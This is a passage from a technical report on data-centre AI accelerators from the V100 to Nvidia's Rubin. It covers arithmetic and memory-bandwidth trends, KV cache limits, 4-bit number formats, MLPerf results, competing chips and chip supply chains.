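From the V100 to the A100, speed grew about as much as the number of transistors. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fitted 2.5 times as many transistors into each square millimetre, while the clock rate fell slightly. The H100 has only about 50% more transistors than the A100 but is more than three times as fast.

The largest factor is that each block does twice the work. Dividing all the transistors on the die by the number of blocks gives 423 million per block for the A100 and 556 million for the H100, an increase of 31%. This crude measure also counts the caches and memory controllers outside the blocks, but it suggests that Nvidia doubled each block's matrix arithmetic with much less than double the transistors. Larger matrix units help because they have less overhead per multiplication. According to Nvidia, the H100's tensor cores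 also use up to 30% less power to deliver the numbers they multiply.

Part of the increase in active blocks came from using a larger share of those on each die. The A100's die has 128 blocks, of which 108 are active, and the H100's has 144, of which 132 are active. Spare blocks allow a manufacturer to disable defective ones and still sell the chip (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The number of active blocks grew by a factor of 1.22, which is the product of about 1.13 from having more blocks on the die and about 1.09 from leaving a smaller share unused.

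A higher clock frequency supplied the remaining factor of 1.3. The new process made a faster clock possible, but Nvidia also allowed the chip to draw 75% more power. This made the full H100 less efficient than its slower version, a plug-in card rated at 350 watts with 114 active blocks and slower memory. In a set of ten applications, the card delivered 65% of the full H100's performance at half the power, or 1.3 times as much work per watt, according to Nvidia's white paper. In both generations, speed per watt rose by less than speed, so a data centre that replaced its A100s one for one with H100s needed considerably more electricity.

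Nvidia described the H100 as six times as fast as the A100. That figure combines the three factors above with another factor of 2 for the move from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers. But the A100 could already do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, and the H100's 8-bit speed is only 3.2 times that. The sixfold figure is a fair comparison for developers who had to stay at 16 bits on the A100 because 8-bit integers, which have no exponent, covered too narrow a range.

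The company also advertised training up to nine times as fast and inference up to 30 times as fast. These figures were projections for whole clusters, and the H100 clusters had a faster network as well as faster chips. On its product page, the company claims a speedup of up to four times for training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

### Epoch AI's study of 47 accelerators

In its 2023 hardware study, Epoch AI set these chips in a longer trend. It collected data on 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers had commonly used in notable machine learning experiments, and compared them with 1,948 other GPUs. To see how much the results depended on individual chips, Epoch AI repeated each analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the data. The main doubling times were:

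| Measure | Chips with data | Doubling time, years | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed | 45 | 2.3 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 32-bit operations per dollar | 33 | 2.1 | 1.6–2.9 |
| 32-bit speed per watt | 43 | 3.0 | 2.7–3.3 |
| Memory capacity | 47 | 4 | 3–6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 47 | 4 | 3–5 |

The AI accelerators were faster than the other GPUs at any given time, but their speed grew at almost the same rate. They led partly because AI developers chose the most powerful chips available.

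The speeds in the table are all for ordinary units, not matrix units. Epoch AI had 16-bit matrix speeds for only eight chips, too few for a trend, so it compared each chip's matrix speed with the same chip's ordinary 32-bit speed. On average, the matrix units were about 5 times as fast in TF32, 8 times at 16 bits and 13 times with 8-bit integers. The H100's ratios were higher, at 7, 15 and 30. In its summary, Epoch AI rounds the 16-bit gain to "roughly 10x" and notes that the data are limited.

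An eightfold gain is three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate. Halving the number of bits normally only doubles the speed, so the shorter format explains only part of the gain. Designers also gave the matrix units a growing share of the chip, so the gain partly reflects how little they prioritized 32-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI has since replaced the 47 chips with a database of more than 180 accelerators, which it describes in *Machine learning hardware* and last updated in November 2026. The database includes chips that developers used to train notable models and others clearly built for machine learning. Epoch AI now estimates that performance at 16 bits grows 36% a year, which gives the same doubling time of 2.3 years as the 2023 study.

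Epoch AI lists matrix speeds as a separate series, but some of them seem to have entered the ordinary 16-bit series too. For the H100, the database lists 130 teraFLOP/s on ordinary units and 990 on matrix units. For Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025, it lists 2,500 in both series, and the two values for AMD's MI300X are also identical. Because those two chips are recent, this makes growth look faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Epoch AI's 32-bit rate at 28% a year, which would mean doubling every 2.8 years.

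Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT found much faster progress. They studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released through 2025, including cheaper models and reduced versions for China such as the H800 and H20. 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and 32-bit speed doubled every 1.67 years. Among the fastest chips of each year, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.32 years.

They give two reasons for the difference from Epoch AI. Their data cover only the chips that most AI companies use, while Epoch AI's trend gives equal weight to many rarely used ones. They also treat ordinary and matrix units as a single series, using the faster matrix speed as soon as a chip has it. They argue that both kinds of unit use the same limited silicon area, so a designer can give up one to get more of the other.

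Epoch AI's trend describes well what buyers of Nvidia chips have received, but it is a weaker basis for forecasts because it includes the one-time jump from ordinary to matrix units. For chips before 2016, it also uses 32-bit speed in place of 16-bit speed, since those chips could not do 16-bit arithmetic any faster. Comparing the V100 with the H100 avoids both problems, because both have matrix units and 16-bit speeds. The V100 reached 125 teraFLOP/s and the H100, five years later, reached 989, so speed doubled about every 1.7 years. This figure is rough because it rests on only two chips, but it suggests that matrix speed was growing faster than Epoch AI's trend even after the initial jump.

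### The memory wall

Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic in both studies. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 3.3 to 3.4 years for capacity and bandwidth, somewhat shorter than Epoch AI's four years. Del Sozzo's team attributes much of the improvement to HBM. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, bandwidth rose to more than twice that of the best earlier data-centre GPU, although capacity was at first smaller.

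The effect of this gap depends on how many operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory, a ratio that engineers call arithmetic intensity. A chip with peak speed P and memory bandwidth B can run a program of intensity I no faster than

speed = the smaller of P and B × I

The two limits are equal when I = P / B. Below this critical intensity, the memory determines the speed and some of the arithmetic units are idle. Above it, arithmetic is the limit. For 16-bit matrix operations (plain 16-bit operations on the P100), the critical values are:

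| Chip | Speed, teraFLOP/s | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Critical intensity, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 21.2 | 0.73 | 29 |
| V100 | 125 | 0.90 | 139 |
| A100, 80 GB | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 206 |

Memory bandwidth rose almost as much as arithmetic speed with the A100, but much less with the H100. To reach its peak speed, an H100 has to perform 295 operations on every byte it fetches from memory, almost twice as many as an A100. The biggest increase in this ratio came earlier, with the first tensor cores.

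Generating text for one user has an intensity far below these values. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read all the model's weights again for each one. The weights do not fit in the chip's caches. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small Meta model with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the H100's largest cache holds 50 megabytes. The chip does two operations with each two-byte weight, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte.

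At that intensity, the A100 takes 8 milliseconds per token to read the weights and the H100 takes 4.8. The arithmetic would take the H100 only 0.016 milliseconds. The H100 therefore generates text for a single user at most 1.7 times as fast as the A100, which is the ratio of their memory bandwidths, although its peak arithmetic speed is 3.2 times as high.

When a model reads a prompt, by contrast, all the tokens are available from the start. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip can use each weight 1,000 times after fetching it, which gives an intensity of about 1,000. Prompt reading can therefore make full use of the H100's extra arithmetic speed, as can the large matrix multiplications in training.

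### Why serving more users does not remove the limit

When an operator serves b users together, the chip uses each weight b times, so the intensity is about b. By this calculation, an A100 would need 156 simultaneous users to reach its arithmetic limit, and an H100 would need 295. Moving both weights and arithmetic to 8 bits does not change these numbers, because it halves the bytes per weight but also doubles the peak speed.

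The number of users is limited, however, by a second kind of data. For every earlier token in a conversation, the model needs intermediate results called keys and values. The chip stores them in memory, in what engineers call the KV cache, and reads them again for each new token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size at 16 bits as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes

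The formula starts with 2 because the model stores both keys and values. A head is one of several parallel units in each layer that relate tokens to one another. For a 4,096-token conversation with Llama 3 8B, the formula gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2, or 537 million bytes.

Users can share the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache. After loading the weights, an H100 has 64 gigabytes left, enough for 119 conversations of this length, so it runs out of memory well before it reaches 295 users. With the memory full, the chip has to read about 80 gigabytes to give every user one more token, which takes 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 2 milliseconds, so the matrix units would be busy less than a tenth of the time.

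Longer conversations make this worse. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes up 17.2 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Developers have changed their models to shrink the cache. In Llama 3 8B, several heads share the same keys and values, so its cache is a quarter the size of the one in the slightly smaller Llama 2 7B. Patel and Singh describe a newer method from the Chinese company DeepSeek that compresses keys and values, making the cache roughly a tenth the size of the one in a model without sharing.

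The H200 has the same peak FLOP/s as the H100, but its better memory lets it generate nearly 60% more tokens per second in total. It can hold 232 conversations of 4,096 tokens each and give every one a new token every 29 milliseconds.

### How the gap has developed

Over a longer period, estimates of how much faster arithmetic speed has grown than memory bandwidth depend on which chips and arithmetic units are counted. Epoch AI's 2023 doubling times imply that arithmetic speed per unit of bandwidth grew about 14% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who include the matrix units, found 32.5% a year at 16 bits. The higher figure is more relevant to AI because the matrix units do most of the arithmetic. Both studies use peak speeds, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that a chip can run at the clock frequency behind those ratings only for a limited time before it exceeds its rated power. The arithmetic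 units may therefore wait for memory somewhat less than the ratings imply.

Patel and Singh conclude in their 2026 review that memory, more than arithmetic, is the decisive constraint on hardware for language models. This fits text generation, but they also find that arithmetic still limits the reading of prompts. Epoch AI likewise wrote in 2026 that memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck in running AI models. It now tracks the combined bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022, which has reached 70 million terabytes per second and has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5).

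That is faster than the factor of 3.3 that Epoch AI found for the world's AI computing capacity. If the two totals cover roughly the same chips, bandwidth across the chips in use has grown faster than computing capacity since 2022, after growing more slowly for most of the preceding decade.

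## 2024 to 2026: the Blackwell and Rubin generations

The H100's die was already close to the reticle limit, so Nvidia could hardly make the next one larger. For the Blackwell generation of 2024 and the Rubin generation of 2026, it put two dies of about the maximum size in each package. It also linked 72 packages into a rack that works as one machine, and made that rack its main product. The largest advertised gains come from computing with 4-bit numbers.

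### Two dies in one package

One alternative to joining dies is to leave the wafer whole. Cerebras, a chip company in California, does this with its CS-3, a single chip the size of a wafer. Most manufacturers cut the wafer up, which makes defects less costly. If defects fall at random, with D of them per unit of area, the share of dies of area A that have none is

e^(−A × D)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a value chosen only for illustration, 44% of dies the size of the H100's would be free of defects, compared with 20% of dies twice that size. A manufacturer that tests the smaller dies and pairs the good ones can therefore use about twice as much of its silicon. Spare blocks increase the usable share of dies at both sizes, but the share remains higher for the smaller dies.

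The drawback of building a chip from two dies is that data has to cross between them. Nvidia's link between the two Blackwell dies carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the chip's memory supplies, so programs can treat the pair as a single GPU.

Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, or 104 billion on each of its two dies. That is only 30% more per die than the H100 has, because TSMC makes both chips on closely related processes. Rubin uses a newer 3-nanometre process and has 168 billion per die. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that Nvidia also moved the circuits for communicating with other chips onto separate small dies. That leaves more of the two large dies for arithmetic.

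| | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors, billion | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed, teraFLOP/s | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed, teraFLOP/s | 1,979 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed, teraFLOP/s | – | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 192 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
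| Rated power, watts | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,800 or 2,300 |

All speeds are dense ratings for the matrix units. The B200 (Blackwell) and B300 (Blackwell Ultra) columns show figures for the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. The B200 is about a tenth slower in an ordinary server.

From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed and the number of transistors both rose about fourfold. Speed per billion transistors therefore stayed almost constant, at 12.4 teraFLOP/s for the H100, 12.0 for the B200 and 11.9 for Rubin. Rubin has two dies where the H100 has one, so each Rubin die is only about twice as fast at 16 bits as the H100's die was four years earlier.

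At 8 bits the gain is ninefold. The block counts and clock frequencies that Chu and colleagues give show how Nvidia favoured the shorter formats:

| | H100 to B200, 16-bit | B200 to Rubin, 16-bit | B200 to Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per block per cycle | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Number of blocks | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Clock frequency | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Product** | **2.5** | **1.75** | **3.5** |
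| Gain in rated speed | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Rubin's matrix units do twice as much work per cycle as Blackwell's at 4 and 8 bits, but no more at 16 bits. The rated 16-bit gain is slightly smaller than the factors imply, possibly because the chip runs at a lower clock frequency in that format.

Performance in other formats fell. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists 250 trillion operations per second for Rubin on 8-bit integers, an eighth of the H100's speed. Nvidia says Rubin's ordinary units reach 33 teraFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, compared with 34 on the H100 and 40 on Blackwell. The company now runs large 64-bit matrix multiplications in several passes on units built for shorter numbers, which gives an effective 200 teraFLOP/s.

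### More speed for more power

Rubin's two power ratings come from Chu and colleagues, who describe them as settings of the same chip. The 2,300-watt setting gives the highest speed, and the 1,800-watt setting gives more work per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* also reported the higher figure, as an increase of about 500 watts over the original plan. Dividing peak speed by the highest rated power gives these efficiencies in teraFLOP/s per watt:

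| Format | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| 4-bit | – | 8.3 | 10.7 | 15.2 |

At 16 bits, Rubin is about 1.2 times as efficient as the H100 and less efficient than the B200. If it could keep its full speed at 1,800 watts, it would deliver 2.2 teraFLOP/s per watt, so the gain over the H100 is at most 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's long-run trend of 40% a year would have produced an almost fourfold gain over the same four years. At 8 bits the gain is 2.7-fold, so nearly all of the improvement in efficiency depends on using fewer bits per number.

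Nvidia says a data centre with 100 megawatts of power can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and it lists the site's 4-bit speed as 1.4 million petaFLOP/s, which is 40,000 times the speed of one GPU. That much power provides 2,500 watts per GPU. At 2,300 watts each, the GPUs would leave only 200 watts per GPU for everything else, including processors, switches and cooling. Nvidia fits them in with software that holds the chips at more power-efficient settings, which it says allows up to 40% more GPUs for the same power. The site is therefore unlikely to reach the listed speed.

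### The rack as the unit of sale

Before Blackwell, Nvidia's usual unit was a server with eight GPUs. The links between those GPUs were much faster than the network between servers, so developers tried to keep the parts of a model that exchanged the most data within one server. The Blackwell rack extended the fast links to 72 GPUs, and the Rubin rack keeps that number. In a Rubin rack, 36 switch chips connect every GPU directly to every other. Nvidia first announced 3.6 terabytes per second of link bandwidth for each GPU, but its product page now lists 3. The network outside the rack provides 0.45 terabytes per second for each GPU.

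The fast links among the rack's 72 GPUs matter most for mixture-of-experts models, a design many of the largest language models now use. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. That saves arithmetic, but the experts are spread over many GPUs, so in every layer each token's data has to travel to the GPUs holding its experts and back. With 72 GPUs linked together, far more of this traffic stays inside the rack. The rack's 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory can also hold a model with trillions of weights and still have room for the users' conversations.

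A Blackwell rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, and many data centres could neither supply nor cool that much in one place. Nvidia therefore also offered a version that spread the same 72 GPUs over two racks, as Chu and colleagues describe. It has no such version for Rubin, whose GPUs alone can draw 166 kilowatts per rack at the higher power setting. For Rubin, Nvidia also redesigned the trays that hold the chips. The Blackwell trays contained cables that often failed during assembly. Jensen Huang has said that the new trays have no cables and take five minutes to assemble instead of two hours.

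Nvidia also changed what it counted as a GPU. In March 2025 Huang decided that "GPU" should mean a die, so the Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, became the NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, and the same rack was called the NVL72. GPU totals based on announcements from this period can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

### How 4-bit numbers work

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, which gives the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A model's weights may be thousands of times smaller than these magnitudes, so each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, stored as an 8-bit floating-point number. A second factor applies to the whole table of numbers.

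If the largest number in a block is 0.03, a scaling factor of 0.005 maps it to 6, the largest available magnitude. A weight of 0.012 becomes 2.4, which the chip rounds to 2 and later reads back as 0.010. A weight of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. One large number can thus cause small numbers in the same block to round to zero, so shorter blocks preserve more accuracy. They also take more space. Each block of 16 needs 64 bits for the numbers and 8 for the scaling factor, or 4.5 bits per number. A rival industry standard, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and needs 4.25 bits per number, but its scaling factors can only be powers of two, so it often cannot use the full range of values.

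4-bit numbers are well established for running finished models, and developers can check whether a converted model still gives good answers. In the MLPerf tests described below, a submitted system running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 has to keep 99% of the accuracy of the 16-bit version.

Training is harder because it consists of a very large number of tiny corrections. If the chip always rounds 2.4 down to 2, the same error can pile up over many steps. Developers therefore use stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.4 down to 2 with 60% probability and up to 3 with 40% probability, so the result is correct on average.

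In the best-documented test, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's own researchers trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8. In the 4-bit version, about 16% of the layers that multiply matrices stayed in 16 bits. That version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the 8-bit version scored 62.62%. The 4-bit version's training loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and about 1.5% higher at the end. In a separate comparison on a smaller model, training with MXFP4 took 36% more data to reach the same loss as NVFP4, so the choice of scaling factors matters a great deal.

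This is good evidence that training mostly in 4 bits can work with very little loss, at least for a model of that size. Nvidia has since used the format in the 2025 round of MLPerf Training, where it had the fastest time in all seven tests. Those tests require a set level of quality, but they take minutes, while real training takes weeks or months. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that it was using NVFP4 to train the larger models in its Nemotron 3 family. It is hard to know how much accuracy the format loses at that scale without 8-bit versions of those models to compare.

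### The 50-petaFLOP/s rating

The claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell at inference is based on Rubin's sparse 4-bit rating of 50 petaFLOP/s. Its dense rating is 35 petaFLOP/s. In January, Nvidia labeled the higher figure only as "Transformer Engine compute" in a footnote, but it now uses "Sparse specification" in the footnote on its product page.

Rubin's sparsity is more useful than the older kind, which required developers to set half of a model's weights to zero in advance. Rubin instead identifies numbers to skip while the model runs. In attention, for example, the model calculates a score for how much each earlier token matters to the current one. Most of these scores are close to zero, so Rubin can keep at most two out of every four and skip the rest in the multiplication that follows.

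Whether this preserves accuracy depends on which values the chip skips. Chu and colleagues wrote in February that it removes only zeros. But at the Hot Chips conference in August, Nvidia described skipping values near zero, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That changes the result slightly, and operators have to switch it on. Nvidia presented benchmark scores that were about as good with sparsity as without. It also showed a pair of nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example. The speedup depends on how many of a model's values are near zero. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the technique will work well, so 35 petaFLOP/s is the safer figure for comparisons.

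### Why the memory bandwidth kept changing

Nvidia has given at least four official figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth. It announced 13 terabytes per second in March 2025 and raised that to 20.5 later that year, according to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*. The figure rose to 22 in January 2026, and the product page now lists 19.2. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes the increase to 22 to competition from AMD's next chip, the MI455X.

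Nvidia could change the figure so late because it depends on how fast the memory runs. Each of Rubin's eight memory stacks has 2,048 data lines. At 10.8 billion bits per second on each line, the total is

8 × 2,048 × 10.8 billion / 8 bits per byte = 22.1 terabytes per second

This speed was well above the industry standard for the new memory, HBM4, and the manufacturers struggled to reach it. In February, Chu and colleagues expected the first chips to ship with a memory bandwidth of about 20 terabytes per second. The current figure is 19.2 terabytes per second, or 9.4 billion bits per second on each line.

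For a single user, the lower bandwidth figure reduces the maximum speed of text generation by 13%. It is still 2.4 times Blackwell's bandwidth, but dense 4-bit arithmetic became 3.5 times as fast. With both weights and arithmetic at 4 bits, and ignoring the cache that each conversation needs, a B200 has to serve about 310 users at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, and Rubin about 460.

### What the benchmarks measure

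MLPerf is a set of tests from MLCommons, an industry consortium. It prescribes the model, the data and the required accuracy, and companies submit results from their own machines. In the offline test of inference, all requests are available at the start. In the server test, they arrive over time and the system has to respond within set limits. Nvidia published the speed per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 in September 2025, which makes it possible to compare measured gains with gains on paper:

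| | Peak matrix speed | Memory bandwidth | Measured, offline | Measured, server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 to B200 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The peak gain in the first row compares the H200's 8-bit speed with the B200's 4-bit speed. MLCommons had not verified the H200 results. In both rows, the measured gains are between the gains in memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed, or close to the arithmetic gain, as expected for a program that depends on both.

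Rubin first appeared in September 2026. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises up to 3.7 times the throughput of the B300 rack. For DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists 1.18 million tokens per second on 72 Rubin GPUs (about 16,400 per GPU) and 2.71 million on 288 B300s (about 9,400 per GPU). If both results come from the same type of test, a Rubin GPU is 1.75 times as fast as a B300. That is less than the gain in either 4-bit arithmetic (2.3 times) or memory bandwidth (2.4 times).

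Software may explain part of the shortfall. The B300's best speed in the DeepSeek-R1 server test rose 2.7-fold on the same hardware in the six months to April 2026, so Rubin's first result is probably well below the speed it will eventually reach. Rubin's first result is 2.8 times the B300's first offline result, from 2025.

Even good results are far below peak speed. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, which takes 74 billion operations. At 16,400 tokens per second, that is 1.2 petaFLOP/s, or 3.5% of Rubin's dense 4-bit rating. Including attention and prompt processing would raise the share, but probably not above 10%.

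Nvidia reports that B300 GPUs trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the same number of B200s in the June 2026 round. It submitted no Rubin results in that round, but it projects that Rubin can train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights using a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

### How a gain can reach 10 or 30 times

Nvidia also advertises ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the B200 rack. The cloud company CoreWeave measured the same tenfold gain with DeepSeek-R1 at one response speed. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claimed a gain of up to thirtyfold for AI agents. These gains are much larger than any increase in the chip's ratings because they compare the machines at a speed the older one can barely reach.

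Rubin's advantage over the B200 grows as users require faster responses. As a simplified example, suppose each GPU holds 64 gigabytes of weights and has to read all of them for every token, along with the cache of each user's conversation. If users want a token every 15 milliseconds, a B200 can read 120 gigabytes in that time, which leaves 56 for the caches. Rubin can read 288, which leaves 224, so it can serve four times as many users. At 10 milliseconds per token, the B200 has 16 gigabytes left and Rubin has 128, which is eight times as much. At 9 milliseconds the ratio is almost 14, and at 8 the B200 only has time to read the weights, so it can't serve any users.

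An operator who sells very fast responses can therefore get a tenfold gain, while one who processes large jobs overnight will probably get a gain closer to the offline results.

### Measurements across different designs

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight types of accelerator, including the A100, the H100, AMD's MI300X, Google's TPU v5e and the Cerebras CS-3, but not Blackwell or Rubin. The CS-3 nominally has 63 times the H100's arithmetic speed and more than 6,000 times its memory bandwidth, because it keeps the model in fast memory on the wafer. With a small language model and few users, it produced each token only 4.4 times as fast as the H100. At large batch sizes, the H100, the MI300X and the TPU offered better combinations of speed and energy use than the CS-3.

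Rated power was also a poor guide to actual power. While generating text, Nvidia's GPUs drew 50% to 60% of their rating, the MI300X about 80% and the CS-3 100%. The CS-3 drew 80% of its rating even when idle, compared with 20% for the GPUs. Golden and colleagues also found that switching off common software optimisations could more than double the H100's time per token.

Getting programs to run was sometimes the main obstacle. Each chip from Groq, a company that specialises in fast inference, has 0.23 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 70 billion weights needs hundreds of them. Golden and colleagues spent about a year and a half trying to run a Llama model on nine Groq racks, and succeeded only with versions that Groq's engineers had prepared by hand. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to work alongside Rubin.

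### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

Epoch AI's database gives these dense 16-bit speeds for Nvidia's B300 and some of its rivals:

| Chip | Release | 16-bit speed, teraFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | August 2025 | 2,500 |
| AMD MI325X | October 2024 | 1,300 |
| Google TPU v6e | May 2024 | 920 |
| Huawei Ascend 920 | October 2025 | 900 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | December 2024 | 670 |

The next chips from AMD and Google came close to Blackwell. At 8 bits, AMD rates its MI355X at 5.0 petaFLOP/s and Google rates its seventh TPU generation, Ironwood, at 4.6, against 5.0 for Nvidia's B200. Amazon rates its Trainium3 at 2.5. Rubin's 17.5 petaFLOP/s put Nvidia well ahead again, but AMD has announced 20 for the MI455X, with 432 gigabytes of memory and 19.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, slightly more bandwidth than Nvidia now lists for Rubin.

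Other companies have also developed rack-sized systems. AMD has designed a 72-GPU rack called Helios, Amazon sells its Trainium3 chips in large linked systems, and Google was connecting TPUs at this scale before Blackwell. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with a 16-bit speed of about 780 teraFLOP/s, for a total of about 300 petaFLOP/s. A rack of 72 B200s reaches 180 petaFLOP/s, but the Huawei system needs several times as much power.

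Comparing measured performance is difficult because Nvidia's rivals take part in few of the tests. Google submitted the TPU v6e to MLPerf Inference in April 2025 but did not submit Ironwood a year later, as Kim points out in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*. AMD had no DeepSeek-R1 result in that round and said it would submit one in future. It entered its MI350 series in the June 2026 training round, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026). Missing results do not mean that a chip is slow, since Google and Amazon use many of their chips themselves and have less need than Nvidia to advertise them.

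The companies are also one another's customers and partners. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip unit, would be the first to work with Nvidia on a new kind of high-bandwidth memory and on using Nvidia's links to connect other companies' chips.

### Plans after Rubin

Nvidia's record with Rubin gives some idea of how reliable its plans are. In March 2025 it promised a rack for the second half of 2026 with 3,600 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit inference and 1,200 at 8 bits. The rack arrived on time, matched the 4-bit figure, and reached 1,260 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits, with almost 50% more memory bandwidth than planned. Other plans changed more. In September 2025 Nvidia presented the Rubin CPX, a cheaper companion chip for reading long prompts, but it is not among the five rack types Nvidia now lists for the Rubin platform.

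At the same March 2025 event, Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027. Nvidia planned to join four maximum-size dies in each package, which would deliver 100 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit inference. That is 25 petaFLOP/s per die, the same as in Rubin, so the gain per package would come entirely from adding dies. The rack, to be called NVL576 after its 576 dies, would hold 144 packages and draw about 600 kilowatts. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra platforms facing design, spec issues* has since reported rumours of warping packages and slow memory. A new generation called Feynman is due in 2028.

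According to the same Wccftech report, AMD's MI500 is expected in the second half of 2027. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would release the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the Ascend 970 a year later.

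## Factories, packaging and memory, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design their accelerators but own none of the factories that make them. TSMC manufactures nearly all the logic dies and joins them to the memory, which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The number of chips the designers can sell therefore depends on a few suppliers, each of which needs years to build a new factory.

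### From wafer to server

A logic die starts as part of a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. About 60 dies the size of the H100's fit on one wafer, but not all of them work. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, the typical share of good dies on advanced processes is 50% to 85%. For a chip with one logic die, Epoch AI calculates the number of wafers a designer needs as

wafers = chips / (dies per wafer × share of good dies × share of good packages)

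If 70% of the dies and 97% of the packages are good, one wafer yields about 41 H100s. At Epoch AI's estimated price of $17,500 per wafer, the logic silicon in each H100 costs around $430, compared with a release price of $34,000 for the H100 itself.

In the CoWoS process, TSMC joins finished HBM stacks to the logic dies. If this step fails, the dies and memory in that package are wasted, so even a small failure rate is expensive. Blackwell needed a new version of the process, CoWoS-L, which at first failed more often than the older one. A design change had largely solved the problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI assumes that CoWoS-L still failed somewhat more often in 2025.

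Server makers mount the finished packages on boards and build the racks. Nvidia says its largest customers brought their Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell racks (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Testing the logic wafer and cutting it into dies | 1–4 weeks |
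| Packaging, final assembly and testing | 8 weeks |
| Bringing a Rubin system into production at a large customer | 1 month |
| Building a new chip factory | 2–4 years, sometimes longer |
| Taking a new process from development to volume production | 5–7 years |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that TSMC finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the fabrication of the logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment, so these intervals are approximate.

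The construction time comes from *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The last row is what TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A chip order therefore takes months to fill if the factories have spare capacity, and years if they do not.

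### How much of the supply goes into AI chips

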